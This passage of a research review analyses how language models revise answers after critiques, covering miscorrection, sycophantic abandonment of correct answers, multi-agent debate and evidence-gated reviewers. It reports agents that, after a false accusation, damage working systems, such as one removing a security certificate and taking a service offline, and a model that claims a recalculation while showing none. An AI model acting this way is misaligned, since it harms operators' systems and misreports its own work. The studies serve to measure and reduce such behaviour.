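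The models are newer, but they also had less left to do after receiving the feedback. On AdvancedIF, the author can see from a failed requirement almost exactly what to add, and a coding report includes the expected output. On an AIME problem, an author told which step is wrong still has to do the mathematics. Much of the apparent resistance to critiques on hard problems may therefore come from the difficulty of the work that remains after the author accepts them.

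How specific the feedback is also matters. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, five models fixed 36.5% of the requirements they had first failed when they tried again without feedback. They fixed 36.8% with feedback from a critic that did not know the grading criteria. When the critic knew the criteria, they fixed 73.8%, so these models made good use of critiques that told them what they needed to know.

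The way a system stores earlier attempts can also affect the result. When Yen and colleagues replaced the full history of attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on medical questions and 6.1 points on the specialist-knowledge tasks, but hardly changed on coding.

### Revisions that follow the critique and still fail

Many of the 367 revisions that satisfied every request still failed their task. Often the author fixed the problems raised in the critique but broke something that had been right. This happened mostly on AdvancedIF and the specialist-knowledge tasks, where an answer must meet many requirements at once, and less often in coding.

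GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements, using its own comments as feedback. Its first attempt failed four of them, including requirements to flag generalizations about groups of people and to use a fixed set of three status labels. The fourth attempt still failed the requirement on generalizations but met the rest. The fifth met that one, but the review failed again because it offered to rewrite material that the model was supposed to refer to someone else, breaking a requirement the fourth attempt had met. Claude Opus 4.7 also broke requirements as it fixed others, but passed on its fourth attempt.

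A low rate of such damage is enough to cause many failures. In the tests with a critic that knew the grading criteria, the best revision broke 2.1% of the requirements that the first attempt had met. If an answer already meets 17 requirements and each has an independent 2.1% chance of breaking, the chance that all of them survive is

$$(1-0.021)^{17} \approx 0.70.$$

The author would then spoil at least one requirement about 30% of the time, even if it fixed everything the critique mentioned. The risk in a typical revision may be higher, because the 2.1% comes from each author's best attempt.

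An author can also do everything a critique asks and still fail because the critique was incomplete. The coding reports showed at most two failed tests, so an author could fix both failures and leave a third fault that the report didn't show.

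## Errors correctly flagged but wrongly fixed

A critic can correctly flag an answer as wrong, and the author can act on the critique but still produce a wrong answer. The fault for such a miscorrection may lie in the critique, even though the author wrote the new answer.

Suppose the author answers $23 to the pen problem, and the critic rejects the answer for the wrong reason, saying that the coupon was worth $2. The author then subtracts $2 instead of $1 and answers $22. The critic caused this miscorrection, because the author did what the critique implied. If the critic instead correctly points out that $2 buys a pack of three, but the author miscounts 12 pens as five packs and answers $9, the author caused the miscorrection.

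### Wrong causes and unsolved problems

A model can be much less likely to fix a wrong answer when the critique points to the wrong step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss families on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. An oracle identified the wrong solutions, and each model named the first faulty step in its own. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. Three Claude models supplied a reference location for each error. The new attempt succeeded 2.7 times as often when the deletion removed the first error as when it did not. In one transcript, a model named a step after the first mistake and failed again. On its next try, it found the first mistake and reached the right answer.

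Part of that difference may exist because models locate errors more easily in problems they can also solve. But when Tyen and colleagues chose the restart point themselves, restarting from the true error location also led to more repairs than restarting from a random one.

Other miscorrections happen because the problem is too hard for the model answering it. In *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered 300 problems that included competition mathematics, financial tables and household planning. In one setup, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers and the model revised after an objection. Llama ended with a right answer in 15.9% of 77 such cases and Qwen in 12.9% of 59, close to the 17.8% and 12.2% they had scored on the full set without any review. An objection therefore gave them another try at problems they could seldom solve. The figures do not separate new wrong answers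 from repeated ones, and some of the objections may have been mistaken.

Whether a model fixes a flagged error also depends on how much the critique reveals. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, models repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors in molecular formulas, formation energies and crystal symmetry when the checker supplied the correct fact. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a detector to flag faulty steps in a calculation, then prompted the model to recompute them. The model corrected at most 11.8% of the faulty steps. It also left unchanged every correct step that the detector flagged by mistake, so it may have been ignoring most of the prompts rather than miscalculating again.

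### The case for miscorrection as the usual outcome

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, argue that when a model changes an answer on a hard problem, the new answer is usually wrong. They split revision into two decisions. In detection, the model decides whether to rely on the earlier answer. In generation, it writes a replacement if it decides not to. This gives four outcomes:

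| Earlier answer | Model's response | Their name for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | keeps it | boundary |
| Wrong | keeps it | inherit-propagate |
| Wrong | changes it to a right answer | detect-correct |
| Wrong | changes it to another wrong answer | detect-miscorrect |

A model can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Nilayam and colleagues count this as miscorrection and report that it makes up less than 2% of all changes.

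The experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning turned off, and Llama-3.2-1B. The questions came from GSM8K, the harder levels of MATH-500, the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA Diamond, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. In the debate condition, three copies of a model answered, then read one another's answers and revised their own in each of four more rounds. In the self-correction condition, a single model answered and then reviewed its answer once. Each experiment ran three times.

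Not every model was run on every test, but 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method produced enough changed answers to analyze. In all 14, more than half of the changes ended in a wrong answer, from 53% for Gemini debating GPQA questions to 94% for Llama-3.2-1B debating GSM8K problems.

The share of answers that models changed varied far more, ranging in debate from 1.3% for Gemini on MATH-500 to 21.0% for GPT-4.1 on AIME. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers, about seven times Gemini's rate, although their first answers were similarly accurate (75.9% and 79.4%). Nilayam and colleagues conclude that adding agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy unless the miscorrection rate falls.

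### What the rate measures

This study counts an error as detected whenever the model changes its answer. A model that solves the problem again and gets a different result therefore counts as having detected an error, even if it never looked for one, and so does a model that rewrites 12π as 37.7. More lenient matching only moved the range to between 51% and 92%, so format differences do not explain the main result.

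Changes from right to wrong are a bigger problem, because they must be more common than Nilayam and colleagues report. In debate, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42% to 33%. The published percentages imply 900 answers per round, so right answers fell by 81, from 378 to 297. Only 27 of the 426 changes ended in a right answer. For a net loss of 81, the model must have changed about 108 right answers to wrong ones, which is a quarter of all changes.

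The same calculation works for other groups. The last column below gives the miscorrection rate only for answers that were initially wrong, excluding right answers that models made wrong.

| Model, benchmark and method | Changes | Reported share ending wrong | Right to wrong (estimate) | Wrong to wrong (estimate) | Changed wrong answers that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, debate | 426 | 93.7% | 108 | 291 | 92% |
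| GPT-4.1, AIME, debate | 431 | 84.2% | 22 | 341 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MATH-500, debate | 1,251 | 80.3% | 274 | 731 | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500, debate | 294 | 73.1% | 70 | 145 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA, self-correction | 126 | 65.9% | 55 | 28 | 39% |

These estimates are approximate because the study's count of changes leaves out answers that the scoring program could not read. Miscorrection is still the more common result in the four debate groups, but not when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own GPQA answers. In that test, GPT-4.1 repaired 43 of the roughly 71 wrong answers it changed, or 61%. Guessing among the other three options would have repaired a third, about the same share that GPT-4o repaired when Tao and colleagues told it that its answers were wrong. Even if the unreadable answers are counted in the way least favorable to GPT-4.1, it repaired at least half of the wrong answers it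 changed. Its accuracy still fell by two points because it also changed about 55 answers that had been right.

The reported rate also tends to rise with a model's accuracy, whatever its skill at fixing errors. Suppose an author changes right and wrong answers equally often. Let A be the share of first answers that are right and g the share of changed wrong answers that it repairs. The share of all changes that end in a wrong answer is then

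$$m = 1 - (1-A)\,g.$$

If an author repaired every wrong answer it changed, g would be 1 and m would equal A. GPT-4.1's starting accuracy on GPQA is about 66%, so an author with that accuracy would appear to miscorrect about 66% of the time even if it made every repair correctly. A miscorrection rate above 50% is therefore not evidence that an author is bad at fixing errors.

Accuracy can rise even when most changes end in a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower it. On AIME, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. About 340 of the 431 changes were from one wrong answer to another. Of the rest, 68 went from wrong to right and about 22 from right to wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a copy of the model can try a different wrong answer in every round, and each switch adds to the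 count of changes that end in a wrong answer.

This result contradicts the prediction that more rounds cannot help as long as most changed answers end up wrong. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting explains the gain, but their accuracy figures match the average accuracy of the individual model copies, not the accuracy of a majority vote. A copy can still adopt a correct answer from the others, so the gain does not show that the models learned to fix their own mistakes.

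Some of the other gains may not involve revision. Gemini's accuracy on GPQA rose from 68.6% to 74.1% in debate, a gain of 97 right answers, but only 54 of its counted changes ended in a right answer. At least 43 of those gains must therefore involve answers that the count left out, probably ones that the program could not read at first. Chen and colleagues found similar gains in other models.

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) had five models review their answers to 1,025 college-level questions in materials science. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the models repeated 56.1% and replaced 28.1% with different wrong answers. In another 9.8%, the review had identified the wrong problem. Miscorrection was more common than repair, since the published accuracies imply that the models replaced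 one wrong answer with another about 400 times, compared with 233 repairs.

### Whether stronger models leave harder errors

Li reports that weaker models repair a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if miscorrections came from a lack of ability. Li separates detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first faulty step, and correcting the answer. Each model attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and then worked on the ones it had got wrong.

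| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-3-Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Called incorrect | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Repaired in one review | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Repaired with a hint about the location | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

GPT-3.5 labeled 137 of its wrong solutions incorrect but repaired only 45, so it left at least 92 flagged errors unrepaired. However, the labels came from a separate prompt, and Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that labeled every solution incorrect would score 100% on this test, so GPT-3.5's high score may partly reflect a general tendency to label solutions incorrect.

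DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without, although Li's abstract describes the hints as hurting all three models. The models wrote the hints themselves, and some hints probably pointed to the wrong step. If so, part of the loss for GPT-3.5 and Claude came from faulty critiques.

Li explains the stronger model's lower repair rate with an "error depth hypothesis", which holds that strong models make fewer errors, but their errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem, and models seldom fix them on a second look. Weak models also make many shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix.

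This is partly a selection effect, because each model reviews a different set of errors. For example, a weak model might make 40 slips and 10 misreadings. If it repairs 40% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings, it fixes 17 of 50 errors, or 34%. A strong model might make only 2 slips and 10 misreadings. If it repairs half of the slips and 20% of the misreadings, it fixes 3 of 12 errors, or 25%. The strong model is better at fixing both kinds of error but has the lower overall rate.

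Li's best evidence that the remaining errors are harder comes from the repeated rounds. If every round had the same chance of success as the single review, three rounds would repair 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude's and 42% of DeepSeek's. The measured figures for GPT-3.5 and Claude are close to these, but DeepSeek repaired only 20%. Extra rounds seem to have helped little with most of its remaining errors.

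The evidence from error types is weaker. Setup and logic errors made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors, 63% of Claude's and 38% of GPT-3.5's. If the hypothesis were right, Claude should have repaired a smaller share than GPT-3.5, but it repaired slightly more. The error labels may also be unreliable, because the models labeled their own errors and Claude had recognized only a tenth of its wrong solutions as wrong.

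The difference in repair rates rests on very few cases. DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 errors, and three more repairs would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Li also cannot separate the effect of capability from other differences between the models, because there are only three, each from a different developer.

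Some of DeepSeek's deep errors may also come from faults in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are mislabeled or badly written. In one question, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". *KisMATH* (2025) puts the figure at about 2%. At these rates, Li's 500 problems would include 10 to 25 faulty ones, and DeepSeek got only 30 wrong. A model can't reliably reach an answer by reviewing its work if the question doesn't support that answer. If each model's errors included 10 such questions and it repaired none of them, the repair rates on the valid questions would be almost the same, at 25% for DeepSeek and 28% for GPT-3.5.

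Newer models do not show a consistent pattern. The outcome counts that Stav and colleagues published for their self-review experiment give the share of wrong first answers that each model repaired:

| Model | Satisfiability problems | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open-ended | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50% | 15% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 24% | 27% |
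| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 22% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 9% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the most accurate first answers on all three. It fixed the smallest share of its errors on the open-ended questions, as Li's hypothesis predicts, but the largest share on satisfiability problems, fixing all seven. Hard errors may remain uncorrected after review mainly when the model cannot easily check a new answer.

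Two other results bear on the idea that shallow errors are easier to fix. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), which tested reasoning about clinical statements, a revision step corrected up to 39% of errors in one category by fixing facts, but it rarely repaired faulty reasoning. However, the step allowed only small local edits, which suit factual slips. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, conceptual errors made up 24.2% of the models' repairs and calculation errors 25.1%. We can't tell which kind was easier to fix without knowing how many of each the models started with.

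### What a high rate can show about the author

A high miscorrection rate among wrong answers limits what better error detection can achieve by itself. If an author repairs 16% of the errors a critic flags, flagging every error would lead it to repair about 16% of them, unless the critiques also became more informative or the newly caught errors were easier to fix. A high rate does not mean that the author would fail if given a better explanation or the correct location of the error.

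A low miscorrection rate doesn't prove that a model is good at fixing errors. A model that always repeats its wrong answers never miscorrects, and more than half of the persistent errors in *MatSciBench* were repeats. The rate needs to be read alongside the number of errors the model left unchanged.

Comparing two authors fairly requires giving them the same wrong answers and the same critiques. Tsui's planted errors partly meet this requirement because they avoid the selection effect in Li's comparison, but some of them were trivial.

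## Correct answers given up after a mistaken critique

When a critic wrongly rejects a correct answer, the mistake does no harm if the model that wrote the answer keeps it. If the model gives the answer up, that is an abandonment. Only a control run without the critique can show whether it was also capitulation.

### The control for capitulation

Suppose an author correctly answers $7 to the pen problem, a critic objects that the coupon applies to each pack, and the author then answers $4. An experimenter can test whether the objection caused the change by replaying the same conversation without the objection but with the request to answer again. One replay proves little, because a language model's output is partly random. But if the author gives up $7 in 30 of 100 replays with the objection and in 12 of 100 without it, the objection accounts for about 18 of the 30 cases.

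Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built this control into a test called SycoLens. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Each SycoLens conversation contains a question, an answer and one line of pushback from a user, who plays the critic, followed by a request to answer again. The control deletes the pushback and keeps everything else identical. The effect of a line is

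$$\Delta = P(\text{change} \mid \text{pushback}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{pushback deleted}),$$

averaged over the questions. The subtraction matters most for unstable models. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers in the control, and a plain count would have blamed the user for all of them.

### What a single flip rate hides

Most tests of sycophancy report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after pushback. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see what this rate combines.

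The first set of questions consists of 240 short moral stories, which the model judges "wrong" or "acceptable". Neither verdict counts as correct, so these replays show how easily a model changes its mind, not how often it abandons a right answer. Some lines of pushback state the opposite opinion, while others dispute the model's verdict without offering an alternative.

| Model | Extra changes after a fairly confident opposing opinion | Extra changes after a mild dispute |
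|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten of the models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under disputes (average correlation −0.01). On a benchmark that uses only one kind of pushback, GPT-5-mini could therefore rank as the most sycophantic of these four models or one of the firmest, depending on which kind is used. The two rankings were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no.

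The effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's 21 repeated answers were split than on stories where all 21 agreed. However, stories with unanimous answers were so common that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing opinions influenced most.

A second set of questions has known answers. The model follows two counters through a series of steps and says whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. There are only two possible answers, so any change either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one. A model that corrects its mistakes could therefore change its answers as often as a model that gives up correct ones.

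Of the six models Huang and Zhang tested on these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after an opposing opinion and by 65 after a mild dispute. The pushback made it recalculate. It showed numerical work in 15% of its control replies but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil forms of pushback, and 85% to 94% of those worked replies ended on the right side. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite after an opposing opinion, giving up right answers more often than wrong ones by 16.5 points. When it showed no work, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one replay, it had correctly followed 54 steps, but after the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation, showed no work and gave a new, wrong value.

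A model can be less likely to abandon an answer under pushback when the conversation already includes a derivation of it, even a flawed one. When Huang and Zhang put a full correct derivation into Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, pushback raised the rate of abandonment by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the earlier answer gave just the value and the verdict. A derivation with a planted mistake also made the model less likely to give up a wrong answer after a dispute. It was uncertain whether derivations protected correct answers on new problems, so including them is a promising remedy but not an established one.

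Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that written reasoning reduces sycophantic changes, more so when the original answer is right than when it is wrong.

### Abandonment among agents

In a debate, each agent reads several competing answers, some of which are usually wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction, using teams of ten copies of the same model. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning and revised its own answer twice. The team then took the most common answer. In isolated self-correction, the copies also revised twice and voted, but never saw one another's work. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and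 from the harder science and logic subjects in MMLU.

| Model and benchmark | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers repaired in debate | Team accuracy, debate | Team accuracy, isolated self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
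| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is by far the worst. Its teams did worse after debating than a single copy answering once (24.7%), and used more than twice as many tokens as in isolated self-correction. Given how often the copies repaired wrong answers and abandoned correct ones, the accounting identity predicts that accuracy will drift toward 13%, and the individual copies ended at 14.4%. In 100 of 300 attempts, isolated self-correction succeeded where debate failed, and in 56 of those 100, a majority of the debating copies had started with the correct answer.

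The 70% seems to reflect the amount of extra text disrupting the model's arithmetic, rather than peer pressure. In a third condition, Bertalanič and Fortuna had the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising. Ministral's team accuracy on GSM-Hard was then 31.3%, 17 points below isolated self-correction. So 17 of the 27.6 points separating self-correction from debate appeared even when the added text contained no argument against the answer. The debating copies also gave their peers' most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with one another less than copies working alone did.

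On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of abandoning correct answers was 6.9% in debate, 6.2% when it worked alone and 7.1% after it read unrelated reasoning. Peers' arguments therefore account for less than one percentage point of its abandonment. Agreeing with a majority is capitulation only if the majority is wrong and the agent had been right. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave the majority's answer 95.4% of the time in the last round of debate, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call the highest sycophancy in their study, but it abandoned none of its correct answers in that round.

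Groups of different models also give up correct answers when they debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Over two rounds of debate, the agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU for a group with two copies of Mistral and one of Llama, but rose from 57.8% to 63.4% for a group with one of each model.

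Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the agents prioritize correctness over agreement. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff for every correct answer and that its goal was to maximize the total. The agents did not abandon correct answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often. The instruction probably failed because it doesn't help an agent tell which argument is sound. An agent trying to answer correctly will still switch to a wrong answer if the argument for it seems stronger.

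Debate can also preserve correct answers. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had three agents solve logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, discussing one character at a time. Agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, and the share of four-character puzzles solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3%. Agents in a wrong majority left it in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model. None of the comparisons had agents work through the characters a second time alone, so some of the improvement may have come from re-solving the puzzles rather than from debate.

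### Finished work under a false accusation

An agent that can edit files and run services may damage working systems when it gives in to a mistaken critique. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an infrastructure leader blames a website's approved security certificate for a fault and asks the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol determined that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the current one would disable secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway and took the service offline. Three other models with the same evidence left the certificate in place and asked the provider to check.

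The benchmark has 365 such tasks. In every scored run, the work is correct before the accusation. The files contain reasons to trust the work, but the agent cannot reach the systems that hold the facts needed to confirm this, so the best response is to leave the work unchanged and ask for evidence. A program then replays later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, to see whether anything broke.

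| Model, running in Claude Code | Runs in which it accepted blame | Runs in which it damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 damaged work more than three times as often as it accepted blame. In 59% of its damaging runs, it cited evidence supporting the work before changing it. Qwen-3.5-9B nearly always accepted blame before damaging the work. Some of the strongest models recognize that a critique is unsupported and still make the change, so getting a model to recognize this is not enough to prevent the damage.

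These rates count all damage after an accusation and do not subtract the damage the same agents would do after a neutral request to review the same work. Some of the damage may come from being told to fix something. Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would do no damage.

Mao and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by adding a rule to the session that required new, checkable evidence before the agent could undo verified work. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions whenever the recent transcript showed a false confession or neglected evidence lowered it to 10.8%. Testing whether either measure would also stop agents from fixing real faults would require a benchmark that includes justified complaints.

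### Which role is at fault

The author model gives up a correct answer when it accepts a false objection from the critic. Either role could have prevented this, so the outcome alone doesn't show which one failed. It is fairer to assign fault based on what the author could have inferred from the critique it received.

A bare "you are wrong" contains no argument for the author to examine. Its only value as evidence comes from the critic's record. Let p be the author's probability that its answer is right, s the critic's recall and f its false-rejection rate. If the critic's mistakes are unrelated to how sure the author is, the probability that the answer is right after a rejection is

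$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{fp}{fp + s(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a critic rejects 75% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, a rejection should lower that to 17%. A 90% chance should fall only to 55%, and a 99% chance to 93%. It is reasonable for a model to doubt its answer when a good critic rejects it without giving reasons, but a model with strong grounds for its answer should keep it.

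The author model seldom has access to the critic's error rates, but it can nearly always recheck its work, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the counter problems. If the critic rejects a correct answer without explanation and the author drops it without checking, the author is mostly at fault.

A false critique is harder to judge when it comes with a good argument. To reject it for the right reason, the model has to find the flaw, which may take as much skill as answering the question. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested this on MMLU questions. After a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option and asked again. No user in the prompt insisted or expressed displeasure. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Longer arguments were clearly more persuasive only for two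 of the smaller Qwen models.

In a further test, the seven models also read arguments that the others had written. Which model received the argument explained 76.7% of the variation in abandonment, while which model wrote it explained only 12.0%. The 12.0% reflects only part of the critic's influence, because every critique in the experiment was false by design. The experiment therefore could not measure the critic's most useful contribution, which is to raise no objection to a right answer. The choice of argument also mattered more than the 12.0% suggests, since using the most effective argument for each question raised abandonment by up to 23.6 points over a model's own arguments. The models ran with reasoning turned off. The rates were also not adjusted for how often models changed their answers without seeing an argument, so they measure abandonment and not strictly capitulation.

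When Nikeghbal and colleagues told models that they had written the mistaken argument themselves in an earlier session, all seven gave up correct answers more often, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The argument was no better than before, so more of the fault lies with the model that gave up its answer.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to give way when the opposing reasoning was of higher quality, and that a full argument led them to correct more wrong answers than an opposing answer alone. But according to Nikeghbal and colleagues' summary of the study, models often deferred to a counterargument in conversation even when they could identify the right response with the two side by side. In those cases, the author could have rejected the critique. When the author cannot find the critique's flaw even in a side-by-side comparison, it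 makes more sense to look for a remedy in the critic.

### Holding firm and accepting correction

Yang and colleagues found in their 2024 study of confidence and critique that prompts which help a model keep right answers tend to make it repair fewer wrong ones. The table gives their averages for Llama3-8B-Instruct over school arithmetic, MMLU and yes-or-no reading questions. The last column applies the break-even formula to those averages.

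| Second prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 90.9% | 29.3% | 76% |
| Urges confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 79% |
| Urges criticism | 67.8% | 48.7% | 60% |

Urging confidence cut the rate of abandoned correct answers from 9.1% to 3.8%, but it also halved the repairs of wrong answers, and the break-even point hardly changed. Similarly, when more of the worked examples showed a model keeping a correct answer, Llama kept more correct answers and repaired fewer wrong ones.

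A simple model shows why firmness alone achieves so little. Suppose an author changes every answer with the same probability c, whether it is right or wrong, and a share g of the wrong answers it changes become right. Then d = c and r = cg, so

$$A^* = \frac{cg}{cg + c} = \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

Making the answering model less willing to change its answers reduces the benefit and the harm of revision in the same proportion, so the accuracy at which revision stops helping stays the same. To raise that threshold, the model has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones or at fixing the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues improved both the rate at which models kept right answers and the rate at which they corrected wrong ones only by fine-tuning them on examples of each.

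Training against sycophancy can run into the same trade-off. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model was right, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, it received evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. Before training against sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the reference note. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

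Ma and colleagues then trained each model to keep right answers under pressure. For three of the models, this reduced yielding on all four datasets. In 9 of those 12 cases, it also made the model less likely to accept true evidence in at least one of the two forms, sometimes by only one to three points. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 32.9 points and justified correction after a reference note fell by 53.7. For Qwen3-8B, which already tended to keep its right answers, the training increased yielding on every dataset.

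Training a model to yield less to mistaken critiques often makes it less likely to accept justified corrections, but not always. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on both goals together, yielding on questions about little-known people and things fell by 46.9 points and justified correction rose by 13.5. Joint training still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 cases. They also found that the internal components involved in yielding overlapped substantially with those involved in justified correction, which may explain these failures.

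However, the evidence notes in their test always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would look ideal, even though the arguments in *Who Flips?* would easily persuade it to give up correct answers.

Some of the trade-off may also disappear when models can reason for longer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a length limit cuts a model's reasoning short, giving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model could finish reasoning, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect.

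### Letting a reviewer overrule only with proof

Another way to protect correct answers is to limit when a critique can overturn them. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compared two rules for a reviewer that could replace another agent's decision. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under an evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer supplied a record showing that the original decision broke a fixed requirement and that the replacement met it. A program checked the record against the data. Neither rule let the original agent respond, so any correct decision lost was overridden by the system rather than given up by the agent that made it.

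The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each of 96 synthetic tasks, they chose from seven policies. The chosen policy had to lie within a set distance of one protected party's preference, and among the policies that did, the best was the one closest to everyone's preferences overall.

With broad authority to revise, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct decisions with worse ones. Under the gate, which allows a revision only when there is a valid proof that the decision breaks a requirement, the models kept all 96, because no such proof can exist against a correct decision. They also repaired as many rule-breaking decisions under the gate as they did with broad authority. On these tasks, the gate prevented only 2 improvements for Qwen and 6 for Mistral, all to decisions that met the requirement but were not the best available.

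Reviewers with broad authority spoiled a much larger share of correct decisions when they chose sets of public projects under a budget. They spoiled 59.4% of Qwen's correct decisions and 40.6% of Mistral's. But when the original decision was acceptable but not the best, they found the best option 51.0% of the time for Qwen and 87.5% for Mistral, and the gate blocked all of those improvements. By the break-even formula, if no decision breaks a requirement, the gate is the better rule for Qwen when more than 46% of the original decisions are correct, and for Mistral when more than 68% are.

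Ali also gave the reviewer an explicit choice to keep the decision, replace it or pass it on. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions in the test, but also all 48 that it could have improved. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions.

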